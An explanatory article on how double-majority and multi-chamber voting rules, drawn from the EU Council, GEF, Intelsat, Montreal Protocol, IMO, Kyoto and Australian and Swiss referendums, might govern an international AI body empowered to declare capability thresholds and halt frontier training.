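# Double-majority and multi-chamber voting rules for international AI decision bodies

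## What a double majority is and why AI bodies might use one

A double majority is a voting rule under which a motion passes only if it wins two separately counted majorities. Amending the Swiss constitution requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In the Council of the European Union, most laws pass only if enough member states vote in favour and those states represent enough of the EU's population. Such rules tend to appear where members differ greatly in size and neither the many small members nor the few large ones will let the other side outvote them.

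Governments that want international control of advanced AI face this difficulty. Suppose they set up a body that could declare that AI systems had reached a dangerous level of ability, and that this declaration obliged developers everywhere to stop training stronger ones. A handful of countries hold most of the computing power needed for this training, while a wrong decision could harm people in nearly every country. No international AI body appears to use a double majority, or to have a binding vote on such a question at all, so the evidence on how a double majority would work for AI comes from treaties on other subjects and from calculation.

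### The vocabulary, with three members

Suppose a body has three member states, A, B and C, which hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent of their combined AI compute. Compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, used to train and run AI models. Any voting rule for this body needs a quota, which is the number or share of votes a motion needs to pass. It also needs at least one chamber, which is a set of voters, or a way of counting the same voters, whose majority a motion must win separately.

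In a state chamber each member has one vote, so under a simple majority any two of the three members can pass a motion. In a compute chamber each member's vote is weighted by its share of compute, so A can pass a motion by itself. A rule that uses only the compute-weighted count, with one quota, is a single weighted vote. Under a double majority a motion has to pass in both chambers.

| Members in favour | One state, one vote (2 of 3) | Single weighted vote (over 50% of compute) | Double majority (both counts) |
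|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | fails | passes | fails |
| B and C | passes | fails | fails |
| A and B | passes | passes | passes |
| A and C | passes | passes | passes |
| All three | passes | passes | passes |

A winning coalition is a set of members whose support is enough to pass a motion. B and C together form one only under the first rule. A blocking coalition is a set of members whose refusal is enough to stop a motion. Under the double majority, A is a blocking coalition on its own, and so are B and C together. A is also a veto player, a member (or a chamber acting as a unit) whose agreement every motion needs. Under the single weighted vote, A is a dictator, a member whose vote alone decides every motion. Adding the state chamber therefore reduces A from dictator to veto player.

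In this example, raising the quota in the single weighted vote to 70 per cent would produce exactly the same winning coalitions as the double majority. A would need either B or C, and B and C would still fall short with their combined 40 per cent. In a larger body, there may be no set of weights that reproduces a double majority in one count, but a second count does not always change which coalitions can win.

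The default outcome is what holds if no motion passes. A veto can only preserve that default. If the three states vote on whether to begin a halt, A's refusal leaves developers free to continue training. If a halt is already in force and they vote on whether to lift it, A's refusal keeps it in place.

### Two designs that share the name

In the example, the three governments each vote once, and the secretariat counts the votes twice, once by number of governments and once by compute weight. This first design is what most people mean by a double majority of states and compute. No member can vote yes in one count and no in the other. A large holder of compute has one vote among many in the state chamber, and any extra influence it has comes from the compute chamber.

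The second design has separate chambers with different members. One version divides the states into groups, such as those that host developers of the most advanced models and those that do not, and requires a majority in each. Each state votes in only one chamber, and where the line is drawn matters a great deal. If only two countries qualified as hosts, a majority of that group would need both, so either could veto a decision however much compute it had. Under the first design, if decisions needed a simple majority of compute, a country with 60 per cent would have a veto, but one with 25 per cent would not.

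Another version pairs a council of states with an expert chamber, a panel of individuals whom governments choose for their technical knowledge and whose vote has legal effect on the decision. A majority of the panel can block the council, and the design doesn't require giving any single state a veto. Much depends on who appoints the panel, because if every government named one expert and told that expert how to vote, the panel would become a second chamber of states. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described this tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments want assessments attuned to political realities, and scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

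Even a chamber of states leaves open who casts each state's vote. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, pointed out that the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards, works because its members hold roughly the same mandate at home. AI has no equivalent, since few countries have an AI ministry and, by that account, none of those ministries can investigate or sanction firms. One delegation might answer to a trade ministry and another to a security agency, and they would weigh the same evidence differently.

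### What the members would be deciding

A capability trigger is a defined level of AI capability whose crossing, once declared, starts a halt or another duty. The definition might concern help with building biological weapons, or cyberattacks that AI agents carry out by themselves, both of which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has named as worries. The case for tying duties to capability, and not waiting for an accident, is that the danger comes first. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argued in November, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, that the release of a sufficiently capable model changes the threat environment before anyone commits an offence or has an incident to report. (Fusco himself wants confidential notification and graded access, well short of a halt.)

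A halt requires several steps, including running the tests and finding that the results meet the definition. A vote could have legal force at the finding step, which is seldom mechanical because evaluators can disagree about whether a test measured the right thing or whether the developer gave them enough access. In September 2026, a group of leaders called for an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Somebody would first have to find that a threshold had been crossed, but the quoted wording does not assign that task to anyone.

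The members could order a needless halt or miss a trigger. A needless halt would do the most harm to the countries whose firms train the models, although users elsewhere would lose something too. A missed trigger could harm everyone. Much of the disagreement about voting rules is about which error is worse, and whether those who would be harmed by one should decide for those who would be harmed by the other.

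At present a single government can make such a decision for everybody. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after concern about a reported bypass of their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update reported that questions followed about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it.

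### The case for each rule

The UN has 193 member states. If each had one vote, 97 governments could order a halt against the wishes of every country where a leading developer works. If votes were weighted by compute, one country with more than half of the total could order or refuse a halt regardless of how the other 192 voted.

People who favour an equal voice for countries argue that all of them are exposed to AI's risks. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters in November that models may come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". He added that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer-security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often get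 no chance to "share perspective in the rules that affect them", as quoted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also wanted each government to have a "kill switch" for the models it buys. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that the UN should lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He noted that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in a discussion of AI.

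None of the three proposed a voting rule, but an equal vote is the obvious way to turn their argument into one, and the General Assembly already votes this way. A defender could add that countries with leading developers already impose risks on everyone else without asking. The weak point is enforcement, since 97 governments without advanced chips cannot switch off a data centre in a country that refuses. It is also unclear whether an equal vote would produce many halts. Gill's briefing also covered developing countries' fear of missing out on AI's benefits. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg interviewed Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who spoke about why governments in the Global South see the risks differently from the few countries that lead AI development.

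A single weighted vote rests on the premise that influence should follow capacity and responsibility, much as the International Monetary Fund ties most votes to members' financial stakes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." He was not proposing weighted votes, but a supporter of weighting would agree with the idea behind his remark. The practical argument is probably better. Governments with the compute would have to carry out a halt, and they are more likely to carry out a decision backed by members holding most of the world's compute. The weights can also follow the figures as new AI powers rise, without renegotiating who counts as important. The main problem is that a member with enough weight to meet the quota alone becomes a dictator. Setting the quota above the largest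 member's share prevents this, but gives that member a veto if the others cannot reach the quota without it.

A third group would leave the matter to consensus among the leading powers. They argue that an agreement holds only if those able to break it want it, and that a small group can reach one sooner. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the September call with Stubb, sees the UN as broad in scope and the G7 and G20 as more focused forums for advancing the talks. Stubb argued there that some safeguards would serve the interests of both the United States and China. The former OECD official in IPS Journal recalled that governments set up the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. This is some evidence that governments can move fast in a crisis, though setting up the agency did not require them to stop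 their own leading firms.

Under consensus every participant has a veto, so the default outcome wins whenever one of them is content with it. The United States and China both stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives, as Dwan and Gill point out in an article cited in Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The UN has discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and in November 2026 governments extended the Geneva negotiations, which run by consensus, to 2028. Those talks involve far more states than a G7 or two-power deal would, so they are only partial evidence against using consensus in a small group. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention uses a milder form, in which members approve country assessments by consensus minus one, so a lone objector, such as the country under assessment, cannot block them.

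A double majority requires a motion to pass two counts, one that gives each state an equal vote and one that weights votes, here by compute. It suits people who think the equal-voice and weighted-vote camps are both right to fear each other's rule. A majority of states could not impose a halt on the countries that hold most of the compute, and those countries could not declare or end one without the support of most states. A declaration that passed would have the support of most governments, which responds to Guterres's concern for legitimacy, and of the countries that hold most of the compute, which would help with enforcement. The drawback is that a motion fails if it loses either count, so some motions that would pass one count alone at the same quota fail under a double majority. If the default is that training continues, the rule makes halts harder to declare, and someone who fears a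 missed trigger more than a needless halt has reason to prefer a different rule or a different default.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

Stubb and Støre published their call on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. Reports differ on how many signed. The published list has 22 names, but two are Finnish (the president and the prime minister) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later the count was 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), and by 20 November Gill put it at 32 states and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the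 launch. Stubb said he hoped to bring in the United States and China.

Støre compared the institution he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb shares that preference but left the form open to avoid some governments' reservations about the UN. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Their call is not binding and contains no voting rule, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, it creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

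In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents because they considered voluntary commitments insufficient (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the call lacked strong enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

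Guterres and Mottley then hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had described the framework beforehand as neither a treaty nor regulation, and the summit closed with a political appeal. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The UN's own two AI bodies, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, date from August 2025. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building shared agreement. Neither body can order a halt. The General Assembly planned an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December and the next Global Dialogue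 for May 2027, but it was still undecided who would enforce any rules.

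## How existing international bodies combine majorities

Treaties on environmental grants, satellites, the ozone layer, climate, shipping and the seabed require two majorities, as does most lawmaking in the European Union. The second majority is based on the money members put in or their population in some cases, and on their share of the regulated activity in others. The seabed treaty sorts states into groups by economic interest and lets each group object.

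Combined majorities tend not to show up in statistics on voting rules. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review based partly on conversations with language models, reports that after the Second World War about 45 per cent of international organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. This classification has no category for double majorities, so a body that uses one falls under another heading.

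### When the second count is money or population

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for projects in developing countries that protect the global environment. It began in 1991 as a pilot dominated by the World Bank, where votes follow shares of capital. Developing countries wanted something closer to the UN's one state, one vote, and donors wanted to keep control of their money. Down To Earth's *Caught in legal limbo* reports that one proposal at a negotiating meeting in Abidjan divided the members into developed and developing countries and required a simple majority in each group. Deadlocked decisions about funds would go to a last-resort vote, and one version of that vote gave the donors a veto.

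The United States proposed a different safeguard that would let a minority of about 40 per cent reject a project. Its delegates cited the Narmada project in India, which the World Bank's board had approved over the objections of other donors. They withdrew the proposal when other rich countries did not support it, as Down To Earth's *South wangles funds, with strings attached* reported.

In March 1994 governments agreed a new charter for the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which replaced the World Bank's weighted voting in response to developing countries' calls for democratic decision-making, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025). Under GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the 32-member Council must seek consensus first. If all practicable efforts fail, any member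 can require a formal vote. The motion then needs the support of 60 per cent of all participating countries, and of countries that have provided 60 per cent of all contributions. Contributions are added up from the pilot phase onward, so a government's large payments in the 1990s still count even if it has given little since. Most Council members represent several countries and can cast those countries' votes separately.

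When the GEF had 177 participants, around 2009, a motion needed the support of 107 of them. Any 71 countries could therefore block it, however little they had contributed, and so could donors that had together supplied more than 40 per cent of the money. These rules thus revived, in another form, the blocking minority that the United States had asked for, and gave poorer countries one too.

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) Council seems never to have used its double-majority rule. Around 2009 the GEF Independent Evaluation Office found that the Council "has never resorted to voting", and the office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* still describes all the Council's decisions as consensual. The rule may matter anyway. Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, draws on the political scientist Ngaire Woods, who described members informally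 tallying how a vote would go from the opinions they heard around the table. If the Council works this way, a coalition that knows it would lose either of the two counts has a reason to compromise.

Some evidence suggests that funding gives donors influence earlier in the process. In the evaluation office's interviews, 74 per cent of respondents thought that donors' periodic funding negotiations largely shaped the Council's strategic objectives. The chairs also decide when consensus exists, which can mean unanimity or only broad agreement. The GEF is evidence that rich and poor countries can accept a double majority and run a fund under it for three decades, but not of how the rule performs when someone insists on a vote.

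Amending the World Bank's founding articles requires a double majority of three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes. In 2004 the United States had 16.4 per cent and could block any amendment alone. In a paper commissioned by the German development ministry, Jakobeit recommended trying GEF-style voting in the Bank for projects and staffing, while keeping the existing rule for financial matters. Other governments had been lukewarm, and a permanent change would have needed an amendment that the United States could veto.

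The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, uses population instead. Under Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union, a qualified majority means at least 55 per cent of the Council's members, comprising at least fifteen of them, who represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. With 27 members, 55 per cent comes to fifteen states. The same article adds that a blocking minority must include at least four members. If only three object, the motion passes even when those three hold more than 35 per cent of the population. (The state quota rises to 72 per cent when the proposal does not come from the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief.)

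Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 per cent of the EU's people, so without the four-state clause those three could block any law. With it, the other 24 states can pass a law even though they represent only 53 per cent of the population.

The EU Council's double majority replaced the voting weights that governments had negotiated in the Treaty of Nice. Those weights gave Germany 29 votes and Poland 27, though Germany had more than twice as many people. The convention that drafted the new system proposed a threshold of half the states and 60 per cent of the population. Spain and Poland, which stood to lose most, resisted, and in 2004 governments agreed on 55 per cent of states and 65 per cent of the population. Poland later argued for votes based on the square root of population, an idea from the mathematics of voting power, but won only a delay. The new rule began in November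 2014, and until March 2017 any member could ask for a vote to be counted under the old one.

Ministers usually avoid using the rule to outvote anyone. The political scientist Dorothee Heisenberg found that the Council adopted about four in five of its acts by consensus between 1994 and 2002, under earlier versions of the qualified majority. When members disagree, the population count can decide the outcome. In January 2026 the Council approved the signing of a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. France, Poland, Austria, Ireland and Hungary voted against, and Belgium abstained, which has the same effect as voting against. Those six have roughly 31 per cent of the population, just short of the share needed to block a decision. Italy, with about 13 per cent, had asked for more time in December and then voted in favour. If it had voted against, the deal would have failed even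 though 20 of the 27 governments supported it.

An outvoted government may also refuse to comply. In September 2015 the Council voted to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, over the opposition of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary took in none of them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken the law, more than two years after the scheme had ended. This happened even though the EU has its own court and large transfers of money between members, and a new AI body would probably have neither.

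Intelsat, which built and ran the first global communications satellite system, is the only one of these bodies whose founders designed the voting rule around a single dominant member. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. The founders allocated votes by expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic, and this gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members could take at most 17 per cent in total, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent.

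On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then proceed with only Canada, Australia and Japan, so the European countries could delay a launch by two months but not prevent it.

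Strictly, this was a single weighted vote with a quota set a fixed distance above the largest member's share. It had the same effect as a state chamber in the three-member example, where A needed the support of one other member and the others could not act without A. It also put a time limit on the middle-sized members' veto but not on the American one.

Washington had the technology to go ahead alone, but it accepted a limit because it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and needed other governments' consent for ground stations. The European governments considered a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. Both sides also knew the terms were temporary, since the interim agreements required new negotiations within a few years. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

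Intelsat's permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent. Amendments needed the approval of either two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the investment, or 85 per cent of the member states, regardless of investment. A member with 40 per cent of the investment could block the first route alone, because the others held only 60 per cent. It would have needed fifteen allies to block the second in an organisation of 100 states. The EU's four-state clause also prevents a large member from blocking a decision alone, but it requires only three or more allies.

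### When the second count is the regulated activity

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on substances already covered without negotiating a new treaty. These decisions, called adjustments, bind every party, including any that voted no, which makes the protocol one of the closest precedents for a binding vote on an AI halt. Under the 1987 text, if efforts at consensus failed, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and the parties in favor had to account for at least half of all parties' total consumption of the controlled substances.

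The Montreal Protocol originally required the countries voting for an adjustment to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Industrialised countries then used most of these chemicals, so together they could block any adjustment. Developing countries used little but expected to use more. China and India stayed out, and without them the ozone layer would have kept thinning even if every other country complied. In London in 1990 the parties dropped the consumption test. An adjustment now needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for easier terms under Article 5 and a majority of all other parties. The parties also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because the fund and the new voting rule were introduced together, it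 is hard to tell how much the rule contributed to their joining.

The consumption test would also have shifted voting weight from the countries that phased out the chemicals fastest to those still using them. The parties avoided this problem by dropping the test early.

The fund's committee has seven developed and seven developing countries. A disputed decision needs two-thirds of the members and a majority of each group, and Jakobeit says the GEF was loosely modeled on this arrangement. He adds that the fears each side had voiced about it became largely irrelevant once the committee started work. As at the GEF, consensus has been the norm, and the parties to the protocol have adopted their adjustments without voting.

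Shipping treaties count tonnage, the size of the merchant fleet each state registers, because a rule on ships does little if the states whose flags they fly ignore it. Under MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt an amendment (acts.co.za, *Article 16 Amendments*). But an amendment to the convention's own articles takes effect only when two-thirds of all parties accept it and the fleets of those accepting make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

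Amendments to the technical annexes follow a faster procedure, in which they take effect unless enough parties object. For example, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) set a date for an amendment on fuel reporting to take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's tonnage, objected beforehand. Governments adopted this procedure in the 1970s because amendments to earlier conventions had waited years for enough ratifications.

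This system was tested in 2025 by the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit ships' greenhouse gas emissions and charge for any excess. In April, 63 states backed the framework, but adoption, due in October, needed a two-thirds majority. The United States threatened tariffs and port taxes, and President Trump denounced the plan the day before the vote. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reported that supporters came to doubt they could win decisively enough, since states with more than half of registered tonnage could still overturn the result by objecting in writing. The meeting instead voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. The IMO's announcement of the adjournment (2025) did not include the tally.

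If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, supporters would have needed 71 votes, and opponents could have blocked the plan with 36. The motion to postpone, which decided the outcome, was not subject to the double test for new rules. It needed only a simple majority, so opponents did not have to find out whether they had 36 votes against the plan. States that had not declared a position could also vote for delay without voting against the plan.

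The tonnage test still mattered at the meeting. Liberia and Panama each register about a sixth of the world's tonnage, largely because foreign shipowners choose their flags. Liberia opposed the framework in 2025, and Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026), which carried campaign groups' statements, listed both countries among those pushing against it the following spring. Together they would have had about two-thirds of the tonnage needed for a formal objection.

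When the committee ended another session in May 2026, the IMO's secretary-general said members were "back on track" but had to rebuild trust (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus on global shipping*, 2026). The campaigners claimed that most states supported the plan. By September, observers thought at least two-thirds supported its central pricing system (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, 2026). If they were right, supporters had the votes for adoption, at least on that point, but they did not force a vote. Another week of talks failed in November, and the committee extended its meeting into 4 December, the day set aside for resuming the adjourned session (PortNews, *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027*, 2026). The committee has postponed adoption to October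 2027 (Arab News, *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*), and a weaker version may replace the original.

This is weak evidence that double majorities cause deadlock, because American threats would have frightened small states under any voting rule, and the IMO prefers consensus and dislikes thin majorities. The observers' figure of two-thirds is also an impression from meetings that were closed to the press. The episode shows more clearly that a body that requires two majorities to act can still shelve a question with a single majority.

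#### Kyoto's entry into force, worked through

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows what can happen when the states with the most weight under a voting rule refuse to join. Under Article 25, it could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A fixed table set each country's share, including 36.1 per cent for the United States, 17.4 for Russia, 8.5 for Japan, 7.4 for Germany and 2.1 for Australia.

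While all the other countries were expected to join, no single country could block the protocol, because blocking required a share of more than 45 per cent and the United States had only 36.1. But the total did not shrink when a country withdrew, so that country's share counted permanently against the protocol. Once countries with a combined share of *w* per cent have withdrawn, any remaining country with more than 45 − *w* per cent can block by itself.

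| Already out | Share still available | Share needed to block alone | Who could block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | over 45% | nobody |
| United States | 63.9% | over 8.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | over 6.8% | Russia, Japan, Germany |

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. That autumn, the other parties roughly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its managed forests. The number of parties passed the required 55 in May 2002. Japan and Germany had ratified by early June, when Australia announced that it would not, which left only Russia undecided. Without Russia, ratifications covered 44.2 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, short of the required 55 per cent. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that Russia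 would speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, which raised the total to 61.6 per cent, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

Russia gained its leverage over the Kyoto Protocol from the American exit, since its own share of the listed emissions never changed. In 1997, with every country on the list, no single country could have blocked the treaty. If the 55 per cent threshold had applied only to the emissions of the countries still willing to take part, which made up 63.9 per cent of the original total, they would have needed only 35.1 points of that total, and Russia could not have held them up. The treaty could then have entered into force with the backing of countries responsible for a smaller share of the world's emissions.

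### When each interest group gets a chamber

The International Seabed Authority, which has a 36-member Council, regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea originally required a two-thirds majority for some Council decisions, three-quarters for others and consensus for a few. The Reagan administration refused to sign the convention, objecting in part that the United States would have too little say in these decisions. Other industrialised countries had similar complaints. In 1994, shortly before the convention entered into force, governments rewrote the seabed rules in an implementing agreement.

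The agreement sets up chambers inside the Council. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining and four to major exporters that mine the same minerals on land. Each of these groups votes as a chamber, and developing states elected to the remaining 24 seats form a fourth. If consensus fails, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that no chamber opposes it by a majority, so a chamber that abstains does not block it. Forethought's overview describes this rule as requiring a majority in favour in each chamber, which is stricter and closer to the test for rejecting a mining plan that the Authority's technical commission has recommended.

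Three states are a majority in a chamber of four, so they can block a motion that the other 33 members support, even if all three are small. Under the EU rule, by contrast, objecting states must either be numerous or represent a large share of the population.

The 1994 agreement revising the seabed mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was meant to win over the United States, among others. It reserved a seat in the consumers' chamber of the International Seabed Authority's Council for the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect. The Clinton administration judged that the changes met the American objections and sent the treaty to the Senate in October 1994. The full Senate has never voted on it, though its Foreign Relations Committee supported it in 2004 and 2007. In 2012, thirty-four senators declared their opposition, exactly enough to deny the two-thirds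 needed for consent. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without going through the Authority.

The United States seems to have stayed out for more reasons than developing countries' refusal to accept weighted voting, which is the explanation Forethought suggests. The administration that negotiated the chambers was content with them, but senators who opposed the treaty also objected to sharing mining revenue and to ceding authority to any international body.

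The Council has made nearly all its decisions by consensus. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish its mining regulations, and the deadline passed in July 2023 with the text unfinished. Members disagreed about royalties, environmental rules and whether mining should begin at all, and their disagreement held up the regulations without any chamber having to cast a veto.

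### Votes that do happen: Australia and Switzerland

Treaty bodies rarely vote, so the best record of double-majority results comes from national referendums. An amendment to the Australian constitution needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. Australians voted on 45 proposals between 1906 and 2023 and approved eight. Another five won a national majority but did not carry four states.

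| Year | Proposal | National yes vote | States in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | Federal power over aviation | 53.6% | 2 of 6 |
| 1946 | Federal power over marketing farm products | 50.6% | 3 of 6 |
| 1946 | Federal power over industrial employment | 50.3% | 3 of 6 |
| 1977 | Simultaneous elections for both houses | 62.2% | 3 of 6 |
| 1984 | Simultaneous elections, second attempt | 50.6% | 2 of 6 |

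The state count changed the results of only five of Australia's 45 constitutional proposals, although people often blame the double majority for the country's reputation for constitutional deadlock. Another 32 proposals lost both counts, and none won four states but lost nationally. Most proposals failed because most voters rejected them. The state count mattered more among the thirteen proposals that won a national majority, stopping more than a third of them.

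Switzerland often votes on constitutional amendments, which need a majority of both voters and cantons. Six of the 26 cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes. Of the several hundred amendments put to a vote by the end of 2025, ten won the popular vote but failed among the cantons. In 2020, for example, 50.7 per cent of voters backed an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for harm abroad, but it won only 8.5 cantonal votes. Four did the reverse, including a 2002 initiative to tighten asylum law, which won 12.5 cantonal votes but lost the popular vote by about 4,200 ballots. Small rural cantons have as much weight as large urban ones, so the cantonal count has tended to stop proposals that cities like.

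In both countries each citizen casts one ballot and officials count it twice, as in the design where each government's single vote counts in both a state chamber and a compute chamber. The two counts usually agree, because a proposal that is popular across the country tends to be popular in most of its parts. There is less reason to expect a state chamber and a compute chamber to agree, because two countries could hold most of the compute and disagree with a hundred others. No Australian state has anything close to that share of the voters.

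Voters in a referendum also cannot bargain over the text or demand forest credits in exchange for a yes vote. Governments can, so an international body may deadlock less often but need more concessions to reach each agreement. The referendum figures leave out every amendment that a government dropped because it expected to lose in the states. The GEF Council's records don't show which proposals were dropped for similar reasons, because every decision in them was made by consensus.

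## Choosing what the second majority counts

For the second majority, alongside the state chamber, the designers of an AI body could count AI compute, financial contributions, population, or votes within a named group of states. The choice would greatly change the balance of power, as the shares of three large countries show.

| Second count | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute supplied since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 1.6% |
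| Contributions, on the UN's 2025–27 budget scale | 22% | 20% | about 1% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% |
| Named group of two (United States and China) | 50% | 50% | none |

The American and Chinese compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research organisation that tracks chips, data centres and models. The Indian figure, which may have been calculated differently, comes from ABP Live's *AI में सॉफ्टवेयर नहीं*, a Hindi news report that gives no source for it.

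Population is the easiest of the four to measure, because most governments run censuses and the UN publishes estimates for every country. It is also defensible in principle, since a missed trigger could harm anyone alive. India and China would gain most. The United States would probably refuse to join a body that gave it 4 per cent of this count, and a halt without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI chips.

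Contributions are also easy to measure from the body's own accounts, but votes would be cheap. The International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, so in an AI body with a similar budget, a government could buy a tenth of the votes for about €40 million a year. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Governments could prevent vote-buying by fixing each member's dues, but the count would then mostly measure national income, which would favor rich countries with little compute, such as Japan and Germany. Poorer countries accepted a count of contributions at the Global Environment Facility, which pays for projects on their territory. They would have less reason to accept one in an AI body, which would mainly impose restrictions.

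A named group of states needs no measurement once the founders agree on the list. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt governed by an Executive Council. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, though it could later admit other states with power over AI development. They argue that having fewer parties makes the agreement easier to change. They expect the two countries' influence, along with benefits for members and sanctions on some holdouts, to bring in nearly all other governments. They may be right, but Britain, France, India and the Gulf states would have grounds to object, and such lists are hard to revise. The five permanent seats on the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War.

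Compute has the closest connection to the decision, because the governments with the chips would have to carry out a halt. With more than half of the total, the United States could defeat any motion that needs a majority of compute. China, the second AI power, would have about a tenth of the count, so it has the most obvious reason to refuse. Countries without chips would have almost no weight in the compute chamber, although the state chamber would still protect them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an inducement for them, a treaty under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The United States might not make that offer to China, whose chip imports it restricts on security grounds.

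### Turning chips into one unit

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be fair. Analysts therefore convert them into equivalents of one model, usually Nvidia's H100. A chip that can do twice as many calculations a second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts them at 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

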